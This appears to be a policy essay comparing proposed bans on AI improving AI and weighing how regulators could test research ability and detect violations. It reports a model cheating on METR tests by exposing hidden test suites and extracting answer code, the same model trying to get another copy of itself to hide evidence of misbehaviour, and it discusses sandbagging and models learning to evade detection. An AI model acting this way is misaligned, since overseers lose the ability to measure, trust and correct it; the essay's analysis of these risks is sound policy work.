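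Khanna's bill could turn out to ban either an activity or a capability. Stan's account describes models that improve themselves and an agency that approves the activity, which suggests a ban on the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a ban on AI that is "capable of improving itself" without human input, which suggests a ban on the capability. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna used similar language on NBC, describing the target as "AI that can train itself". A company that owned such a model but never let it train itself would comply with the ban Stan describes but violate the one Common Dreams describes.

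Khanna also told NBC that nobody can build this kind of AI yet. If so, his ban would have almost no effect on the companies today, which may be why he thinks it "should not be controversial". But it would also leave current uses of AI in research alone, including those that have already made research faster.

#### Banning the research itself

MIRI's approach avoids a problem that the other three texts share. If a laboratory publishes a better training method, an outsider usually can't tell how much of it came from a model. Under Article VIII the outsider doesn't need to know, because whether the ban covers the method depends on its subject.

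It also covers kinds of AI that *A Narrow Path* leaves out. The found-systems definition exempts AI that people write by hand, on the reasonable assumption that it is easier to understand. Article VIII restricts research into alternatives to machine learning, presumably because one of them could produce the same danger. A law that describes present methods too exactly will probably miss future ones, and the annotations point out that even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016, doesn't fit neatly into the stages in which companies build models today.

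A drawback of Article VIII is that it restricts what people may think about and tell each other. Governments could not fund, publish, host or teach banned research. The annotations on If Anyone Builds It compare this with American law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave rise to the doctrine that some information is "born secret", whoever thinks of it. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop The Progressive from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech. The government has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. These precedents show that states do restrict knowledge, but far more people learn to train neural networks than worked on hydrogen bombs. A ban that a court might uphold for a bomb design could be much harder to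 defend for a university course.

The agency could change the list of restricted subjects and move research between Controlled and Banned, and researchers could ask it where the boundary lies. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can foresee every useful idea, but it makes the treaty's effect depend on the agency's later decisions. Article VIII could end up forbidding almost all AI research or only requiring reports on it.

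#### Who would answer for a violation

Khanna's new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license training and deployment and have independent auditors working inside every frontier laboratory. The Trump administration opposes such licensing. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before a model's release, although an act of Congress would override the order.

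The criminal penalties Stan describes apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. It is unclear whether a company that runs a self-improving model only in its own laboratory has "deployed" it. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this ambiguity by covering internal deployment, and Khanna's drafters could copy its wording.

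Khanna knows that a US law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so he wants an enforceable treaty between the two countries. He argues that China, as a more closed society, has even more to fear from AI that escapes control. Article VIII would require every member state to prevent banned research by "any entity" in its territory, including universities, hobbyists and the largest companies.

### Banning any use and banning full autonomy

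A ban on any use of AI in AI research stops work that a ban on full autonomy allows. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes Dan Shapiro's scale of AI involvement in software development, numbered from 0 to 5, which shows the range of uses between the two. At level 0, the AI completes lines of code as a person types. At level 1, it writes unimportant snippets that a person fully reviews. At level 2, the AI and a person write code together, and the person still reads every line. At level 3, the AI writes most of the code and the person reviews it full-time. At level 4, the person helps write the specifications, as a manager would, and agents do the work. Level 5, the "dark factory", runs without people.

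A strict ban on any use of AI in AI research would forbid all six levels. *A Narrow Path* would allow part of level 0 and perhaps some of level 1, because it exempts typo corrections and trivial functions. A ban on fully autonomous improvement would forbid only level 5. Levels 2 to 4, where much of the industry's work now happens, would be illegal under *A Narrow Path* but legal under Khanna's summary.

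Research can be fast even with people involved at these levels. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If an AI does the work in five days and a person spends another five checking it, the project takes ten days. Research is then ten times as fast, and a ban on full autonomy allows this. If the AI later needs only one day, the project takes six. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than the five days of checking, so competition gives the company a strong reason to shorten the checking.

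Review quality can fall even if the number of reviewers stays the same. If agents make 2,000 changes to a company's training software in a week, and ten people each spend 30 hours reviewing them, the reviewers have nine minutes for each change. That may be enough time to check a corrected label on a graph, but not to understand a new way of rewarding the model. The company could still truthfully tell a regulator that a person had approved every change.

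A ban on full autonomy therefore does little to prevent a fast sequence of increasingly strong models. It can keep someone in a position to notice that something is wrong and stop it, which is a real benefit if that person has the time and knowledge to do so. The Beijing wording is better than Khanna's summary here because it requires assistance as well as approval, and an employee who just clicks "approve" hasn't obviously assisted. But one could argue that paying for the chips is assistance.

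Some drafters might prefer to require a particular kind of human involvement. For example, a law could bar anyone from training a frontier model with a method unless a named employee can explain the method to an inspector. The company would then have to slow down whenever its staff stopped understanding the work, and inspectors could check compliance by interviewing the employee.

Another approach is to limit how much of the work may go ahead without human review. Governments don't yet have the data this requires, but a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would begin to collect it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would let federal evaluators ask companies for estimates of how much AI-driven development they complete without human review, and for the methods they used. The provisions the office describes would monitor this work without forbidding it.

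Setting the limit would be difficult too. The Institute for Progress suggests identifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, then setting thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move its chips and staff to safety research or to new applications of AI. But experts disagree about where the thresholds should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

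Another argument against banning any use is that it would prevent a safer form of research. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) recommends that developers build AI to do research with people, instead of AI that improves itself. People and AI would define the goals together, and developers would deliberately train AI to collaborate well. The paper argues that collaboration skills would improve with effort, as coding skills did. A ban on full autonomy would still allow this approach. The weakness of the argument is that a very good collaborator already has many of the skills needed to work alone. If a company trains a model to propose experiments to a person, it can later let the model approve its own proposals.

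### Five hard examples

The definitions give different answers in five common situations. In each, people at a large laboratory start the work, choose its goal and check the final result before using it.

| | *A Narrow Path* | Beijing statement | Human Control Over AI Act | MIRI's Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant writes training code | Forbidden unless the code is trivial | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the code contains a better method |
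| One model grades another's answers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the grading method is an improvement |
| A model writes training data | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the way of making the data is an improvement |
| A small model learns from a large one | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the technique is an improvement |
| A search program speeds up training software | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed | Restricted |

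For the Beijing statement and Khanna's bill, the answer is the same in every row because both depend on what people do, which doesn't change from row to row. The answer depends on the AI's contribution under *A Narrow Path*, and on whether the result is an advance under Article VIII. These entries are interpretations of short texts, and a court or an agency could read them differently.

**An assistant that writes training code** is the case that affects the most people. Clark (2026) wrote in May, in *Import AI 455*, that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have them write the tests and check the code too. Under *A Narrow Path*, almost all of these people would have to change how they work.

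The exemption for typos and trivial functions is less clear than it looks, because a small edit can have a large effect. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* explains that models often train successfully despite mistakes in the software around them. An AI that finds and fixes these mistakes could therefore speed up training noticeably. If one wrong character wastes 5% of the computing time in a $100 million training run, a coding assistant that corrects it saves $5 million, which is more than many researchers save in a year.

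The same essay mentions AI-written tools that display what is happening in a training run. Such a tool helps a person come up with a good idea but doesn't propose ideas itself. Whether the AI that wrote the tool played a "major role" in the resulting improvement is a matter of opinion.

In the later part of training, a company may have a model answer a question several times while a second model scores each answer. The training program then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People write the grading instructions, but they can't read millions of scores.

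A laboratory could easily comply with a rule that a person must approve the training run, but a rule that a person must approve each score would make the method impractical, since one million scores at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. *A Narrow Path* would probably forbid this use of AI, because the grader's scores decide how the weights change, which is a major role in the ordinary sense. Khanna's summary would probably allow it as long as people set up the run. A model that wrote its own grading instructions and then trained on its own scores would come much closer to what he wants to ban.

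**Synthetic data** is training material that a model produces, such as practice problems with worked solutions. If a model writes ten million problems and staff check a random 1,000, they have seen 0.01% of the data but can estimate fairly well how many problems are faulty. Whether that is enough human involvement depends on whether the law is meant to limit errors in the data or to govern who decides what the next model learns.

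A ban on training with AI-written material would also cover developers who never intended to use any. The web now contains a great deal of text from chatbots, so a company that collects web pages will collect some of it. To avoid this, the law would have to forbid only the deliberate use of AI-written data or permit it up to a set share.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. It is debatable whether this improves AI, because the small model gets much better but usually remains a little worse than the large one, which already existed.

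The small model can still matter a great deal for automated research. If it does nearly the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the laboratory can run ten times as many copies on the same chips. The Beijing statement covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an AI that distilled itself without people would probably fall under this wording if the copy were nearly as good, but not if it were much weaker. Article VIII is the clearest of the four texts on this point because it covers improvements in efficiency as well as in ability.

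Distillation also makes it harder to decide whom a ban should cover. A developer can send questions to a competitor's chatbot and train a model on the answers. The competitor's model has then improved another AI, and the competitor may not know it.

**A narrow search program.** Some systems use a language model as one component of an automatic search. In FunSearch, an early example described by Google DeepMind (2023), a language model proposes programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones go into a database that the model draws on for its next proposals. More recent research applies the idea to systems software, the programs that move data and divide work among computers. SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In* explains that researchers traditionally define a problem, build a way to test solutions, and then spend weeks or months repeatedly devising and testing them. The new systems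 automate this last step.

These searches are also cheap. ADRS (2025), the project's own report, presents selected case studies in which language models beat the best existing solutions nearly every time. Most of the solutions took less than eight hours and cost under $30 to find. The cases came from areas such as networking and databases, not from model training, but a laboratory could use the same method to look for a faster way to move data between the chips that train a model. It could run 1,000 such searches for about $30,000.

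*A Narrow Path* doesn't make clear whether it would ban a search like this. The language model that plays a major role in the search is a found system, but it improves ordinary software rather than a trained model, so a lawyer could argue that no AI has improved another AI. The policy also doesn't make clear how it would treat the resulting software, which neither a person nor a training program wrote. It would be strange for a ban on AI improving AI to allow one of the cheapest ways of speeding up AI development, so the drafters should probably extend the policy to software used mainly for training. Article VIII would restrict the resulting software because that software makes AI development more efficient. Khanna's bill would probably allow the search until the program started to improve the language model it relies on, without anyone choosing the goal.

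Rules based on what AI is used for are also difficult for companies to enforce on their customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it announced safeguards that would quietly make the model less effective at certain requests related to AI research, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. The developer and blogger Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers about, for instance, the design of AI chips. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread criticism. A request about chip design looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a rival laboratory, so a company that judges requests by their subject will often block harmless ones. Customers also have good reason to want to know when a company restricts their requests.

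### The dispute over the cost of the Narrow Path condition

starship006's criticism came out within days of the plan. The blogger accepted most of the plan's conditions but thought that "No AIs improving AIs" should not be in it, while describing this view as only semi-weakly held.

The condition is meant to keep the feedback between AI systems and AI research slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop a determined actor from using AI to get past safety limits. starship006 said it was fairly controversial how likely or important an accidental explosion in AI abilities is, and thought other measures would deal better with malicious actors. On this view the condition adds little, because the plan already forbids AIs that could escape their environment and keeps general intelligence below superhuman levels.

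starship006's criticism was more practical, expecting the condition's line between major and minor contributions to be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. For example, the blogger would call a function that runs a hyperparameter search, which tries different training settings to find the best, trivial, but a regulator might not. Many programmers also let an assistant write a first version that they could have written themselves and then edit it, and it is hard to say how much time this must save before the assistant's contribution becomes major. Laboratories would also have an enormous incentive to fight a rule that interferes with their main work. starship006 preferred a simpler plan based on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even when a model tries to get round them.

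In the online discussion of the plan, its authors replied that the Phase 0 policy solves much of this problem. They argued that it applies only to found systems, so it affects a very small subset of all AI activities and leaves most innocuous software alone. A commenter then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since gradient descent finds their weights. The commenter wrote that if so, the policy was still fairly onerous.

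The commenter is right about the definition. Limiting the ban to found systems protects spreadsheets, compilers and hand-written search programs, which a careless law could have included. It doesn't protect coding assistants, the tools AI researchers most want to keep. The policy may affect a tiny share of the world's software but most of the work in an AI laboratory.

Since 2024, the condition has become much more demanding, because researchers who used to accept suggestions from an assistant now have it write nearly everything. But its purpose has also become less speculative. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed suggests that the feedback that motivated the plan has begun, though it is not evidence of an explosion. "Fairly controversial" is therefore a weaker objection than it was when starship006 made it.

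A vague boundary also matters less if regulators can revise it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a secondary source, a participant in a June 2025 policy hackathon looked for faults in all six of the plan's policies. The participant first corrected vague definitions, and concluded that the policies on what AI systems can do were not technically sound. Moving the ban on AI research into those policies, as starship006's argument suggests, would therefore not necessarily make the ban easier to apply.

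Narrowing the range of things that people are forbidden to improve is probably a better way to reduce the burden. Nearly every useful AI tool is a found system, so a ban that covers only the use of found systems exempts little of what researchers do. If the policy instead forbade only major improvements to frontier models, the hospital engineer with the X-rays could keep using the chatbot, and so could most companies that train small models for their own use. The frontier laboratories would still bear nearly the full burden, which would be reasonable, since they are the most likely to start the process that the condition exists to prevent. Another commenter on the plan doubted that even this would be enough, because better training methods can come from people working outside the large data centres that regulators would watch.

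## Testing whether a system can automate AI research

An official who enforces Rule C must decide whether a particular model can automate AI research. No single test settles that. Researchers measure parts of the ability with short engineering tasks, attempts to reproduce published papers, and long, open-ended projects. They also estimate how much faster a laboratory works once its staff have the model. The best models now beat skilled people at some engineering tasks but fail at the open-ended projects, so whether a model counts as research-capable depends heavily on which test the law specifies.

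### Engineering tasks and replications

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher does with small experiments, but people decide the goal and the scoring method beforehand.

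Most research benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, use tasks whose results a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the most accurate model. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work on the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits. Automatic scoring makes these tests cheap and easy to repeat, but they cover only problems for which someone has already decided what counts as a better result.

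Other benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce existing research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, reruns the code and checks whether the results hold. According to Anthropic, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. A researcher who can't reproduce a paper probably can't write a good one, so this is a sensible minimum. But it is far from the whole job, because someone else has already found the right question and the right experiment.

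### Time horizons

METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person. Its standard test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. If a model finishes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. The eight hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish in thirty minutes.

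In 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate supported METR's view that the model carried little risk of automating AI research. A moderate error would not have changed that conclusion, because even the top of the range was under six hours.

The method worked much less well on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a hidden test suite, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how METR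 scores these attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a success probably overstates a model's research ability, because finding a loophole is a different skill from solving the problem. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the problem honestly if it had found no loophole.

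Suppose Rule C banned any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, which is one working week. Sol would be legal if testers counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and illegal if they excluded those attempts or counted them as successes. A law that uses time horizons would therefore have to specify how to score cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That inference is reasonable, but it would fail for a model that was a sudden leap in capability.

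In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated time horizon results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new test adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

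In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that these horizons describe real work, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks while work inside a company is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks. In that data, the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would have predicted. If he is right, a ban based on time horizons would cover models that are much less useful for research than their scores suggest.

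### Open-ended projects

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that no program can score. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the agent's work as conference reviewers would. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

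The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether developers can describe and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, rented chips for experiments and open web access.

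The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The engineering surprised the team's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of eleven had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

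The agents failed at the decisions in between. Their first ideas resembled the original authors', but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent on the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then used the remaining days to argue that no good solution existed. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

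Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the data-table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. Sol clearly improved on Opus by using a real dataset, where Opus had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for a proper experiment.

This is the most direct evidence on whether AI can do research alone, but it comes from only two papers and five runs, two of them trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limitations don't make the negative result suspicious, because the graders described specific flaws and the team published both reviews, although it withheld the detailed logs of the data-table project.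 They do mean that the two rejections are only a rough measurement.

METR's November tests of newer models had similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Anthropic project in which agents reached 97% and two researchers reached 23% is consistent with these findings, because people had given those agents a numerical score to improve.

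Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. This judge preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The percentages make the models look better than they are, since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The increase is more informative because the moments stayed the same.

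### Speed-up inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

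Agents also fail some tasks. If they attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 70, they have completed at most 34 without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the unclear ones, so the true share is uncertain. A prosecutor under Rule C could quote the announcement as an admission that OpenAI has a research-capable system, and OpenAI's lawyers could cite the intervention rate in response. The court would need the law to state how independently a system must work to count as research-capable.

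METR tried to measure the effect on a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying the company's internal data, including unreleased models' scores. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

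METR's overall estimate is that the pace rose to about 1.9 times its old level, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

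The estimates have risen quickly. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic, in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not claim a doubling. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR's higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His worry is legitimate, but a government could not take a company to court on evidence that only the company and its chosen reviewer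 have seen.

### Whether research ability separates from general ability

Rule C is much cheaper if research ability is a distinct skill that developers can remove. The limited evidence suggests that it isn't.

Among Anthropic's models, those that are better in general are also better at AI research. Anthropic (2026) found Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, less capable than the stronger Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. It judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability, and thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the two are comparable on many general evaluations too. But these are a few models from one company, which probably trained them in similar ways.

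A proper study would compare dozens of models from several developers on both kinds of test and control for release date. Newer models score higher on almost every test, so without that control, two unrelated skills would look related.

Developers can limit some of a model's skills. According to thezvi, Opus 5 lags behind Anthropic's strongest models at cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Anthropic also limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not use it to test the upper end of current ability. But a limit on the version of a model that customers use doesn't prove that the weights lack the ability.

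There is better evidence for a gap within research, between engineering and judgement. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. With a similar setup, the newer Opus 4.8 could not produce a publishable paper. A drafter might conclude that Rule C should target research judgement, not coding.

This would spare today's coding assistants, but the judgement they lack doesn't seem specific to research. Kirgis and colleagues point to an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times with a notepad for lessons learned, and didn't improve. Leading models also still fall for trick questions with false premises. The failures in philosophy that METR found fit the same pattern. A model that learns to notice when an approach is hopeless will probably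 be better at medicine, law and business as well as AI research.

If research ability can't be separated from general ability, Rule C in effect bans general-purpose models above a certain level of capability. Developers could comply only by stopping at that level or by building narrow systems, such as a model built just to predict the shapes of proteins. The ban might still be worthwhile if the danger is great enough, but legislators would have to justify the loss of the most useful general models.

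### Whether a test can show that a system is not capable

Completing a month-long research project shows that a model can do such work, but a model that fails might still succeed with different instructions, tools or resources. An official enforcing Rule C needs to be confident in the failures too, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks the ability would allow a dangerous system.

When a system fails a test it could have passed, the most common reason is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without its extended reasoning, and the papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders. More reasoning improved the results. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, couldn't work properly with the team's scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. A bug in the scaffold also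 forced 14 restarts in one final run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The team doubts this changed the outcome, since the two papers were similarly bad.

Small interventions can also affect results. On PostTrainBench, where agents improve small language models within a time limit, the published results for GPT-5.5 carry a note that people prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Without those prompts, the same weights would have scored lower. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before their own runs, only one ruled out that a better scaffold could fix a failure to produce even moderately good research. The rerun with Sol makes a weak scaffold a less likely explanation for their result, but establishing this required a second model and a second scaffold.

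A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer has a motive to train a model to sandbag if a high score would make the model illegal. A model could also learn to sandbag without anyone intending it, if it recognises tests and a low score would serve its goals.

Anthropic had another model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or refusals. The sample included transcripts from the final model and two unfinished versions. If a check of this size is reliable and finds nothing, the testers can be about 95% confident that visible sandbagging occurs in fewer than 0.3% of transcripts.

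The check can find only what appears in the transcript. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, paraphrases Anthropic's position as saying that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The blogger doesn't expect this to stay true, and thinks it would fail when it matters most. He is right that checking more transcripts wouldn't help, because a model that never mentions its plan leaves nothing to find in any of them.

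METR found Sol's behaviour both reassuring and worrying. Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Because this behaviour was fairly obvious, METR took it as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR warned that if future models misbehave much less often, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

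Testers can reduce these doubts but not remove them. They can give the model extra training on similar tasks, which makes it less likely that a failure is due to poor prompting. They can also compare its test scores with the work it does for the company's own staff. If a model fails four-hour tasks in the test but regularly finishes twelve-hour tasks for staff, testers should investigate the difference.

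If no test can rule out research ability, Rule C needs a safety margin. Suppose legislators consider a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, and testers think a skilled thief could get a model to a horizon three times as long as the one they measured. The legal limit would then have to be about 53 hours. For a model close to the limit, the law could also put the burden of proof on the developer instead of the government. Both changes would make the ban safer but bring it closer to covering products that people already use.

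### Whether a threshold can spare the models already on sale

A ban with thresholds based on engineering or replication would cover coding assistants already on sale. AI systems already complete nearly all the tasks in CORE-Bench, a replication benchmark, and the newest ones improve training code far more than a skilled researcher could in a working day.

A time-horizon threshold could be set higher, but models would reach it soon. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models will reach 160 hours in about seven months and 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about twenty months.

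Building the test may be harder than choosing the number. Timing two people on each of fifty 160-hour tasks would take 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about $1.6 million at $100 an hour. A government could afford that, but it would struggle to finish before models became too capable for the test. METR uses estimated times for its longest tasks, which is an understandable shortcut, but defence lawyers would attack it.

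A test based on the speed of a whole company's progress might not cover the released models, though only by accident. Anthropic's current safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company crosses when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

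The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2, so it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. A prosecutor couldn't prove in a criminal trial that it had, nor could Anthropic prove that it hadn't. Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

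Expert testers can also disagree about the same models. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is manageable when it leads to a discussion of safeguards, but it would be much more serious if one side's answer required the company to delete its product.

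Tests of open-ended research are the best candidates for a legal ban to use, since no model has passed them. For example, a law could ban any system whose papers score at least 4 out of 6, a borderline acceptance, on a third of a set of unpublished questions. Opus 4.8, Sol and the models that METR tested in November would probably stay legal under this rule.

Dangerous progress may not require a model that can clear such a high bar. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled with models that its staff use mainly as assistants. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, a laboratory could become several times faster without having a system that the ban covers.

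If no threshold both allows today's products and bans dangerous ones, legislators could exempt existing models by name and ban any new one that does clearly better on the same tests. This avoids having to define research ability in absolute terms. But it limits new models to roughly the level existing ones have reached when the law passes, and better scaffolds would still make the exempt models more capable. It would also reward any company that released its strongest model just before the deadline.

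A shadow evaluation would at least be practical for a regulator. Thirty questions at $3,000 each would cost $90,000 in model credits, and the agents could work on all of them during the same week. It would be harder to find thirty research teams willing to hand over unpublished work and spend days grading the results. The regulator would also need new questions for each round, because the answers would soon be on the web.

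## Detecting the use of AI to improve AI

To enforce Rule A, an inspector has to find out how research was done. The finished product rarely shows this, so the evidence has to come from records of the work and from people who saw it. Most of those records belong to the company being inspected.

### Records of the work

Usage logs are the most detailed evidence. A company that runs a model can keep every request and answer, so an inspector could read what a person asked for and what the model then did on its own. The volume is large but manageable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions between people and agents. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people.

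Sorting customers' sessions by purpose would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of those 400,000 sessions were forbidden AI research, and a classifier flagged 90% of the forbidden sessions and 2% of the innocent ones. It would flag 3,600 violations and 7,920 innocent sessions, so about two in three flags would be wrong.

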